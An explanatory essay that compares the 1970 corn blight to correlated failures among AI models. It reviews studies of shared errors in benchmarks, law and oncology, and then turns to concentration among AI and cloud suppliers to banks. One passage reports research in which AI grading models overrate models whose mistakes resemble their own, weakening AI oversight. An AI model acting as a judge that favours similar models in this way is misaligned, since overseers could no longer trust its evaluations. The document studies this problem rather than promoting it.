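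The 1971 harvest set a record for yield, but the new seed was only part of the reason. In late August about 55 percent of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild blight, and a little under 20 percent had more severe blight. Bauer mainly credits the weather, because a warm spring let farmers plant early and a cool, dry July and August slowed the fungus. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and according to Pataky the average yield was 10 percent higher than ever before.

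Selection among the hybrids might have corrected the error without any pathologists, but more slowly. Terry Williams, a research scientist at Pioneer, had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid, 3369A, which the company hadn't yet put into T cytoplasm. The field looked so much healthier than its surroundings that farmers drove long distances to find out what his father had done differently. They could have protected their own crops by planting the same hybrid, without knowing why it worked, but only while it kept its normal cytoplasm. If Pioneer had met the demand by converting 3369A to T cytoplasm to save on detasseling, farmers would have bought a hybrid with the same name but without the protection.

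By a rough calculation, selection by yield alone would have been slow. Suppose that T cytoplasm covered 87.5 percent of the acreage and suffered the whole 15 percent loss, so that its fields yielded about 17 percent less than the others. If every year were as bad as 1970, and each kind's acreage grew only in proportion to its yield, normal cytoplasm would need more than ten years to reach half the crop. Farmers who copied their neighbors would have shortened this considerably. But the pathologists knew which component to replace, so the companies could replace it throughout the crop in two years.

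That knowledge would have been little use if every inbred line had existed only in T cytoplasm. The pathologists could have told farmers why the next crop would fail, but the seed companies would have had no other seed to sell them.

### The 1972 study

The epidemic led scientists to ask whether other crops had the same weakness. The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, studied the question in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). The study traced the epidemic to a "quirk in the technology" that had made the country's corn plants, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins".

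The study also found most other major crops "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". It attributed this to economic and legal causes, such as food companies that wanted one kind of crop and marketing rules that required particular kinds of fruit and vegetables. Its main recommendation was to broaden the genetic base of the major crops. It was lenient on the Philippine papers, noting that neither had warned of an epidemic. Hooker, who had checked the Philippine findings in 1963, helped write the study.

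The study had less effect than its language might suggest. Doyle wrote in 1985 that varieties derived from six inbred lines still covered 43 percent of American corn acreage. South African breeders withdrew T cytoplasm after their own outbreak in 1974, four years after the American epidemic, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

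### Bad luck or a predictable failure

Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, consider the epidemic an unusual and unlucky result of an advance that made seed production more efficient. They disagree with the many textbooks that blame breeders for ignoring the dangers of uniformity, and they regard the epidemic's quick end as an example of what public research can do. Hooker had also defended the breeders in 1971, arguing that they had no reason to suspect the cytoplasm because genes in the nucleus determined resistance in almost all known crop diseases.

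This is a fair defense of the breeders of the 1950s, but it is less convincing for the late 1960s. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, note that a second fungus with the same specificity to T cytoplasm appeared at about the same time as race T. This second fungus caused the yellow leaf blight that Worf had studied. Because two fungi exploited the same weakness within a few years, the episode looks less like a freak event.

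A similar epidemic had struck American oats in the 1940s. Farmers had widely planted oats with a gene called *Pc-2*, which breeders had introduced to protect against crown rust, a fungal disease. Another fungus, which made a toxin that killed oats with this gene, caused widespread destruction in 20 states.

The timing of the epidemic was bad luck, and nobody could have predicted race T itself or the year it would arrive. But anyone who knew that 85 percent of the corn had the same cytoplasm could have worked out how much of the crop a single new strain might reach. The epidemic was national because so much of the corn shared that cytoplasm.

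Others doubt that the damage was exceptional. The blog post *Blight is right* quotes a commenter who showed an audience at CIMMYT, an international corn and wheat research center, about 70 years of American corn yields without the dates. Nobody in the audience could pick out 1970. The post concedes that the year stands out only a little more once the long upward trend is removed, and that the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more harm.

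The comparison shows that a rich country with full granaries can absorb such a loss, but we can infer little from it about countries without such reserves. The biologist Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, thought a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. A drought also ends without anyone changing the seed, whereas corn with T cytoplasm would have been just as vulnerable the next spring. *Blight is right* defends a narrower version of the usual lesson, which is that the diversity that matters is in the genes that determine whether a plant gets the disease. The 1970 crop had almost none of that diversity.

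### Variety in the part that matters

Rice growers in China's Yunnan province tested this idea on a large scale. Rice blast, a fungal disease, badly damages the sticky (glutinous) varieties that people there like to eat, but many hybrid varieties resist it. In the late 1990s, Zhu Youyong and colleagues at Yunnan Agricultural University worked with the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) to plant the two kinds together. Borromeo, Leung and Mew report that they planted one row of glutinous rice for every four or six rows of hybrid rice. Susceptible plants therefore made up only a fifth or a seventh of the rows, so a spore from one of them was likely to land on a plant it couldn't infect.

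In large field tests over two consecutive years, the glutinous varieties suffered less blast when farmers grew them in a mixture. The mixture soon covered 42,500 hectares. Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001), in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, point out that the researchers had built their method on what local farmers already knew.

A 2001 trial on more than 3,000 hectares in neighboring Sichuan is harder to interpret. *Rice Today*, IRRI's magazine, reported that the mixture yielded 0.5 to 1.0 tons per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. But a drought had kept blast low everywhere, so disease control probably doesn't explain much of the gain. The plants in the mixture also stayed upright in a rainstorm that knocked over glutinous rice grown alone.

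Japanese breeders have shown that a crop can look uniform and still vary in its resistance to disease. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how Niigata prefecture converted its most prized rice, Koshihikari, into a set of lines that differ in their resistance to blast fungus but keep the same eating quality. Farmers planted mixtures of these lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005, and managers adjusted the mixture as they learned which strains of the fungus were spreading. American corn in 1970, by contrast, varied visibly in many ways but shared one weakness.

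Mixtures can also help when resistant seed is scarce. Wheat blast reached Bangladesh in 2016, and breeders soon released a resistant variety, but there still isn't enough of its seed. *Mix and manage* (Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues, 2024) reports that mixtures of wheat varieties can maintain yields even when the disease is severe.

### How to look for a shared component

The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) names three things to track in a crop: the area under each major variety, the evolution of pests and diseases, and how genetically alike the major varieties are. It found genetic similarity the hardest to measure, partly because private breeders don't publish the pedigrees of their varieties. With small changes, the same approach works for any population whose members may share a hidden component.

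An assessor starts by listing the components each variant depends on, including those its maker bought or inherited. She should list a component even if nobody can say how it might fail. In 1965 an expert would probably have left cytoplasm off a list of disease risks, because the science of the time gave no reason to include it. She should pay particular attention to components that spread quickly because they save every producer the same cost, as T cytoplasm did.

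She then works out how much of the total output depends on each component. For corn, this means measuring acreage rather than counting varieties. Suppose ten banks screen loan applications with ten different products, and no product handles more than 15 percent of the loans. If the contracts show that six of the products, which together handle 70 percent of the loans, are built on the same foundation model, a flaw in that model can affect all of those loans. The banks may also share a credit database or a cloud service, and she needs a separate figure for each.

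For every component with a large share, she asks what single cause would make it fail everywhere. Reports of failures elsewhere can help her find one, even if local conditions seem different, as they did to Duvick. The best test is Worf's, which compares two variants that are identical except for the suspected component. A negative result rules out only the causes that the test included, so it can mislead, as Hooker's 1963 trial did. Genetic diversity does not rule out a shared weakness. American chestnuts were genetically diverse, but they shared a susceptibility to the chestnut blight fungus, which nearly wiped them out. The Council considers such cases unusual.

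Finally, she should find out what could replace the component and how long that would take. The replacement must already exist, and somebody must be able to produce it in quantity. American seed companies had fertile versions of their lines, winter fields in warmer places and workers to pull the tassels, but they still needed two winters to replace the seed for the whole crop.

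## Measuring whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem before AI developers. Designers of safety systems hoped that if several teams each wrote a program from the same specification, the programs would have unrelated faults, and a majority vote would cancel them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, when about 130 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

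The students hadn't copied each other. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Overlapping training data is another reason for AI models to make the same mistakes.

### A small example

Developers rarely publish everything that went into a model, so researchers compare models' answers to questions whose correct answers are known. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options. Each model is right on 800, and they give the same answer on 760. Much of that agreement would be expected from their accuracy alone. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would both be right on 640 questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000) and both wrong on 40. If they picked wrong options at random, they would pick the same one on about 13 of those 40, so they would agree on about 653 questions in all.

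Looking only at the questions both models got wrong is more informative. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the models chose the same wrong option on 60. If each model chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time, so 60 percent is nearly twice the chance rate.

Some of the excess may come from the questions themselves. Suppose 200 of the questions are hard, and each model misses 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each still makes 200 errors, but two independent models would both miss 80 questions instead of 40. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. If one wrong option on every hard question attracts 70 percent of the errors, and the other two attract 15 percent each, independent models would agree on about 51 percent of their joint errors, which is only modestly below 60 percent.

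If a person uses one model to check the other and investigates only when they disagree, she will miss the 60 errors on which they agree, whatever explains their agreement. She would have missed about 13 if the models had been independent and had picked wrong options at random.

### Agreement on public leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two leaderboards, which publish many models' answers to the same questions. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options, and the figures were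 60 and 33 percent. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, but one was probably developed from the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, like a farmer who planted two corn hybrids with the same cytoplasm.

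They then estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement. On Hugging Face, where developers disclose more about their models, a shared maker added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture (the underlying network design) added 7.6. On HELM, a shared maker added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 percent of their joint errors. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the predicted rate rose to about 74 percent.

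The effect of accuracy is hard to interpret. Stronger models already get the easy questions right, so their errors are on the questions that remain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although more accurate models may choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

For a task closer to real use, the researchers had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. These scores have no official answer, so they rated some of the pairs by hand and subtracted the human rating from each model's score. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This correlation measures something different from the leaderboard agreement rates, and it may be too high, because an odd human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

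Correlated errors also distort tests of new models, because developers often use one model to grade another. A grading model that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, compares two models' actual agreement with the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. In the example above, the models agreed on 76 percent of questions and their accuracies predict 65.3 percent, so the score is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A score of 0 means no more agreement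 than accuracy predicts, and 1 means complete agreement. Where possible, CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models were.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used the résumé scores to simulate what happens when many employers screen applicants with AI. In the simplest version, all firms fill the same job, and each interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If they all use the same model, three quarters of the applicants get no interviews, no matter how many firms there are. If 20 firms each ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent (0.75 to the power of 20) would get none. When the 20 firms used a variety of models, around 20 percent still got none, about the same share as if five or six firms had ranked at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job rather than rejected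 by mistake.

The next version added competition for applicants. Each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job, and the results are averages over 1,500 simulated markets. Among the markets that used AI, firms did worst when they all relied on the same randomly chosen model, because the applicants whom humans had rated highest were then less likely to be hired. Firms did best when they used recent models from the five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

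Sharing a model even helped the applicants who found work, because those the model ranked highly received many offers and could choose the firm they liked most. It also reduced the benefit of applying to more firms. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

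This is good evidence against choosing worse models merely because they differ. But the simulation covers a single round of hiring, and the researchers had human ratings to identify the good applicants. Without such ratings, real firms could discover that the best models shared a blind spot only if somebody hired the people those models rejected.

### Law, medicine and fact-checking

The models in that simulation date from 2024. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Models that missed the same question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

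This figure is hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' 60 percent because Manrique and colleagues report it without a chance rate. If it measures how often two failing models choose the same wrong option, the chance rate would be 33 percent for models choosing at random among three wrong options. If it measures the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random would score 67 percent on average, and a single failing model would always score 100.

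The researchers' test of voting is clearer. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 74.6 percent for the average model and 90.5 percent for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so somebody who had to pick a model without such a test would have done better to take the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best.

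The gain is still much smaller than 15 independent models would give. If such models were each right 75 percent of the time, the majority of 15 would be right about 98 percent of the time, and the majority of three would be right 84 percent of the time. So these 15 models voted about as well as three independent ones. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting can't be used to tell which one.

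A few of the joint failures came from flaws in the test. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received, or on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

The models in the oncology study failed together far more often. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 treatment decisions. They took 1,586 of these from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers, and the rest from published cases of colorectal cancer. On 42.1 percent of the items, no model gave a fully correct answer. Even a user who always knew which model to trust on each item would have been right on only 57.9 percent of them. With just three well-chosen models to pick from, that user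 would still have been right on 50.7 percent.

In 66.4 percent of the published cases, no model gave the "correct" answer. This is weak evidence that the models were wrong, because the "correct" answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done, and journals prefer to publish unusual treatments. The guideline items are a better test, and on 35.7 percent of them no model was right. Zhang and colleagues don't compare this figure with what independent errors would produce, but their scores imply that nine models with the same individual accuracies and independent errors would all have failed on about 4 percent of the items.

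Difficulty probably accounts for much of that gap. All nine models failed on 77 percent of the items that required sending a patient to a different section of the guidelines, but on only 22 percent of those that required choosing between treatments permitted at the same point. Bad answer keys account for little of it, since two oncologists checked 80 of the items that no model had solved and both rejected the official answer on only two.

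Models that all fail may still fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed too early to an action or treatment on about 21 percent of the guideline items, while the other seven models did so on 4 to 8 percent. If one model recommends a drug and another recommends getting a missing test result, their disagreement can alert a doctor to a possible error even when neither answer is fully correct. Joint failures are more dangerous when the models give the same wrong answer.

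A common remedy is to have a model from another company check the first one's work. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on 300 real claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Two models quote evidence for and against a claim, a program checks that the quotations are genuine, and an auditing model judges what each quotation establishes. The researchers gave the same evidence to four models from three families. Using an auditor from a different family did not make the certified verdicts more accurate or more independent of the original judge.

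Asking the same model several times worked slightly better than asking it once. The judge with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was right on 186 claims with a single reading, and on 196 when five readings, each with the evidence in a different order, were put to a vote. A larger judge from the same family was right on only 156, mainly because it declined to decide more often. Pavlíček and colleagues used fairly small models and a single kind of task, so cross-checks may still be useful elsewhere, but the results do mean that a buyer should test whether a second supplier's model catches the first one's errors before relying on it to do so.

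### Predicting shared failure from models' writing

An assessor may not have a large set of questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used models' ordinary writing to try to predict which ones would fail together. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected about 50 answers per model to each prompt. They measured how much a compression program could shrink two models' texts when it compressed them together, because texts with many patterns in common compress well together.

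They repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the texts and subtracted the part that the copies explained, to separate patterns in the order of the text from differences in which characters the models use. The remainder is their estimate of how differently two models generate text. It uses only the models' output, not records of how developers made the models.

Tieman and Markou compared this estimate with the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Their baseline accounted for tempting wrong options by using the wrong answers that the other 36 models chose. But it used each model's overall error rate, so failures on generally hard questions could still count as shared failure. Pairs of models whose writing differed more failed together less. Average excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the most different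 fifth, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak. With the models' capability and similarity of meaning controlled for, the rank correlation was −0.216, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the remaining variation. The relationship also depended on the correction based on scrambled copies. Without that correction, pairs whose texts differed more failed together slightly more often. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group of them more reliable. For now, an assessor could use the method to decide which pairs to test first.

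### The choice of baseline

One of Kim's coauthors later helped write the most serious criticism of such measurements. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers from the same answers. In the version they used:

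probability of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative bell curve, turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the formula also accounts for tempting wrong options. With this baseline, the models' excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

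The formula can hide shared errors, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the models were independent. When the second experiment covered only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess correlation almost vanished. It reappeared as other companies' models were added. The formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so a question that all of OpenAI's models miss for a shared reason looks like a hard question. In the same way, an analyst with data only on T-cytoplasm corn might have blamed the losses of 1970 on a bad season.

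Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of answers, some baseline is flexible enough to make the models look independent. An analyst therefore can't choose a baseline from the data alone. She has to decide which similarities she would expect anyway, give her reasons, and check whether her conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

When Jo and colleagues followed this advice, they got different results for the two leaderboards. The models on HELM differed mainly in overall ability, and the researchers could not tell whether the models shared errors beyond what difficulty explains. The models on Hugging Face's leaderboard formed two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

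Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, contrast the fear that one kind of model will exclude the same people everywhere with the opposite fear, that equally accurate models will treat the same person in arbitrarily different ways. They compared 50 models and found that the models were similar, but that changing the wording of the instructions produced some variety. A job market could therefore have both problems, with some applicants rejected by every model and others whose chances depend on which model a firm uses.

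Changing the baseline doesn't change how often the models failed together. The 15 legal models voted like about three independent ones, and all nine oncology models failed on more than a third of the guideline items. There is also good evidence that models from different brands aren't necessarily independent. We know less about how much of the overlap comes from the way developers build their models, and whether better models will fail together more often.

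The remedy depends on why the models make the same mistakes. If two models share errors because of their training, a model built differently may catch them. If the question is hard for every model, adding a model from a third supplier won't help much, and the user needs another kind of check, such as a specialist or the original document.

### From benchmarks to deployed systems

Most of these tests deliberately exclude the rest of the system in which a model would be used. Manrique and colleagues gave their models no internet access, and Tieman and Markou gave theirs no tools. A law firm's AI assistant might look up the relevant statute and so avoid a misconception that all the models share. But two assistants built on different models might consult the same outdated database and repeat its errors. An assessor should therefore test the complete systems, including their instructions, data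 sources and human reviewers.

Small tests also miss rare failures. Two systems that never fail together on 305 questions might still do so on as many as 1 percent of similar cases (the usual 95 percent upper limit is about three divided by the number of questions). Knight and Leveson needed a million inputs to study programs that rarely failed. Even a million ordinary questions might not include the unusual event that makes every system fail, just as Hooker's corn trial didn't include race T.

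A benchmark also needs known answers, so it can't directly test decisions nobody knows how to judge. An assessor can use past cases whose outcomes are now known, such as loans that people repaid or defaulted on. But a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and if every bank uses similar models, no other bank learns it either.

Finally, leaderboard averages give every pair of models the same weight, however many people use them. Many of Kim and colleagues' 349 models may handle few real decisions, so an assessor should weight the pairs by use, as she would weight corn varieties by acreage.

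## Counting how many independent models and operators decisions rest on

Before an assessor can weight models by use, she has to find out which model each decision rests on, and she can rarely tell from the product's name. Suppose a bank clerk screens loan applications with a program from a small software firm. The program may send each application to a foundation model that another company developed. An operator runs that model, often in a cloud company's data center, which depends on chips from yet another supplier. Two banks can share a supplier at one of these layers but not at another, so the assessor has to count each layer separately.

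### Twenty lenders and three models

Suppose twenty lenders each handle the same number of applications. Twelve use model A, five use model B and three use model C, so the models have shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent. Competition authorities commonly measure concentration by adding up the squares of such shares:

H = 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

The effective number of suppliers is 1/H, or 2.25. It is below three because A has most of the business.

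If the models' errors were unrelated, 2.25 would also be the effective number of independent judgments. Suppose instead that lenders with the same model make identical errors, and that the errors of different models have a correlation of r. If we pick two lenders at random, allowing the same one twice, they have the same model with probability H. The average correlation between their errors is therefore H + (1 − H)r, which is the same as r + (1 − r)H. As in the pooling formula, the effective number is the inverse:

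effective number of independent judgments = 1 / (r + (1 − r)H)

At r = 0.6 this is 1/0.778, or about 1.3. For most purposes, the twenty lenders are closer to one judge than to two.

Spreading the lenders more evenly over the three models would raise the number only to 1.4. Even if every lender had a different model, it would be 1.6. But if the lenders kept their present shares and r fell to 0.2, it would be 1.8. An assessor therefore learns more from a good estimate of r than from precise market shares. She has to measure r on the kind of decision she is assessing. (The value of 0.6 is close to Kim and colleagues' figure for résumé scores.)

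Counting loans instead of lenders can change the result. If A's twelve lenders handle 80 percent of the loans, B's handle 15 percent, and C's handle 5 percent, the effective number of suppliers drops from 2.25 to 1.5.

The counts at the other layers can be quite different. Suppose ten software firms each sell programs to two of the twenty lenders. One company operates both models B and C. Models A and B run in one cloud and C runs in another, but both clouds use chips from the same designer.

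| Layer | Shares of the lenders | H | Effective number of suppliers | What one failure could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Ten firms with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 | A wrong setting misleads two lenders |
| Model | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.445 | 2.25 | Twelve lenders wrongly reject the same kind of applicant |
| Operator | 60%, 40% | 0.52 | 1.9 | Twelve lenders lose their model, or get a changed one, on the same day |
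| Cloud | 85%, 15% | 0.745 | 1.3 | An outage stops seventeen lenders |
| Chips | 100% | 1 | 1 | A shortage keeps all twenty from expanding |

Counting only the programs would give ten suppliers. The correlation r applies to the model layer because it concerns wrong judgments. For an outage, the largest share is more informative because it shows how many lenders could stop at once.

### Concentration among suppliers to finance

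Some of the best data come from British finance, because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ask firms who supplies their AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three largest model providers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The three largest cloud providers had a 73 percent share of the cloud providers named, somewhat lower than in 2022.

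The regulators published their next survey in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, the three largest providers now account for 54 percent of firms' relationships with suppliers of model APIs, which let a firm send requests to a model that someone else runs. For cloud and computing, the figure is 79 percent. Third parties supply 39 percent of the firms' AI systems, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. They supply 53 percent of the systems that firms consider most important.

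The direction of the change is clearer than its size. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the respondents and the questions changed between the surveys. The number of firms responding rose from 118 in 2024 to 196 in 2026, but most of the detailed 2026 findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. The survey results also count relationships instead of decisions, so a model on trial in one department may count as much as one that screens every loan.

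The combined share of the top three suppliers limits H but doesn't determine it. If the top three model suppliers have 18 percent each and all the others are tiny, the effective number of suppliers is about 10. If one supplier has nearly all of that 54 percent, it is 3.4. At r = 0.6, however, the effective number of independent judgments differs little between the two cases, at 1.6 in the first and 1.4 in the second. For cloud providers, the same method gives an effective number of suppliers between 1.6 and 4.8.

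The results were similar in a global survey of the industry, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). In it, 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's, 35 percent used Anthropic's and 15 percent used those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These add up to 183 percent, so the average firm used nearly two of the four. But a firm that uses a model once a week counts the same as one that uses it for every customer. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies have 88 percent of the enterprise market. That is much higher than the British 54 percent, but it isn't a share of decisions either.

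The Cambridge researchers also found that 48 percent of financial regulators use OpenAI's models. A regulator that used the same model as a bank to check the bank's decisions would tend to miss the mistakes the bank had missed.

The concentration among model suppliers is a warning about the decisions that firms may hand over to these models next, but weaker evidence about the loans they approve today. Most of the AI agents in the 2026 British survey recommend actions to people, who then decide. Only 2 percent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments. In 2024, foundation models made up only 17 percent of AI uses, while gradient boosting, an older method that combines many small decision trees, made up 32 percent. Banks can train gradient boosting models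 on their own customers, so their errors may have less in common. By 2026, generative AI had reached 56 percent of systems.

Firms may not know what they depend on. In the British survey, 77 percent relied on deep technical understanding to oversee the systems they had built, but only 24 percent did so for third-party systems. For the most important third-party systems, 81 percent relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* (2026) reports that 91 percent of 1,000 executives surveyed by IBM and the consultancy Oxford Economics said they didn't fully understand their dependencies across AI vendors, models and infrastructure. IBM sells technology to companies with this problem, so some skepticism about the exact figure is warranted, but the British results suggest a similar problem. Banks will probably give an assessor an incomplete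 list of their dependencies, so the assessor will have to ask their suppliers as well.

### What regulators and rating agencies are watching

Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned of "systemic dependency" in August 2026. Eastern Eye reports its concern that an outage at one large AI or cloud provider could hit several banks at once. Moody's also expects that a few dominant suppliers could raise their prices. It thinks banks have some protection because they are experienced in negotiating technology contracts and control their own data.

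British oversight of suppliers is furthest along at the cloud layer. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) reports that since July regulators have been able to supervise certain services of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. The Treasury added five more companies in November, among them BlackRock, Bloomberg and the payments firm Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist developer of AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to add specialist AI developers as the financial sector uses more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

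In March 2026, Britain's competition authority was also considering whether to give the cloud providers Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", a legal label for companies with entrenched market power, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

Rules about keeping services running won't reveal a model that wrongly rejects the same kind of applicant at twelve lenders, because the model can do this for years without an outage. Outages are obvious within minutes, and supervisors of cloud companies know how to plan for them.

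### A shared model or a shared operator

Sharing a model and sharing an operator create different dangers. Suppose ten banks download the same open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run, and each runs it on its own computers. No company can take the model away, but all ten banks share its flaws. If the banks instead rent five different models through one cloud company, their mistakes may differ, but a single outage or change of terms can stop all of them. Banks that all rent the same model from its developer face both dangers.

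An operator may withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX had bought the company, which makes a coding tool, and proposed November 12 as the date. Other customers could keep using the models, but Cursor's users would lose them all at once in Cursor. A general suspension, like that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026, affects every product that relies on the model.

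A mistaken shutdown notice can show how much customers depend on a model. Tech Trenches' *Vendor Lock-In Is Measured in Time, Not Money*, a software practitioner's blog post, describes an email in which OpenAI told its customers that it would soon shut down text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns documents into lists of numbers that software can search. OpenAI sent a correction the same day, but the blogger, whose firm runs such systems for dozens of clients, had already started to work out the cost of switching. A different model produces incompatible numbers, so the firm would have had to process millions of documents again, which would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

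Updates are harder to notice than withdrawals. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record outside experts discussing how little control firms have over their vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. If an update makes model A stricter with self-employed applicants, twelve of the twenty lenders become stricter on the same day, though none of them chose to. A customer comparing lenders might reasonably take this for twelve separate decisions.

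In October 2025, an outage at the cloud provider AWS disrupted websites around the world. In FedScoop's *The self-inflicted wounds of tech monoculture* (2025), the procurement specialist Michael Garland recalls that people lost access to banking services, students couldn't reach their study materials during exams, and British residents had trouble finding information about their pensions. A week later, Microsoft's cloud services failed too.

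Because these outages came a week apart, a firm that could switch between the two clouds might have kept running through both. Separate operators can therefore protect against outages even if their models make similar mistakes. Form3, for example, runs its payment service in several clouds at once. Few companies are set up this way. Garland cites a study by the consultancy Bain in which 71 percent of companies used one cloud provider, and the rest spent an average of 95 percent of their cloud budget with one. For a company that splits its spending 95 to 5 between two clouds, the effective number of suppliers is 1.1.

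A second supplier is useful in an outage only if the firm can move to it quickly. ITPro's *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* reports a survey in which 11 percent of organizations said they could leave their largest cloud or infrastructure provider within three weeks, while 55 percent said leaving would take more than three months or was impossible for now. The hosting company Leaseweb, which ran the survey, has a commercial interest in the result because it wants such organizations as customers. But the British regulators also found that only a minority of financial firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud provider.

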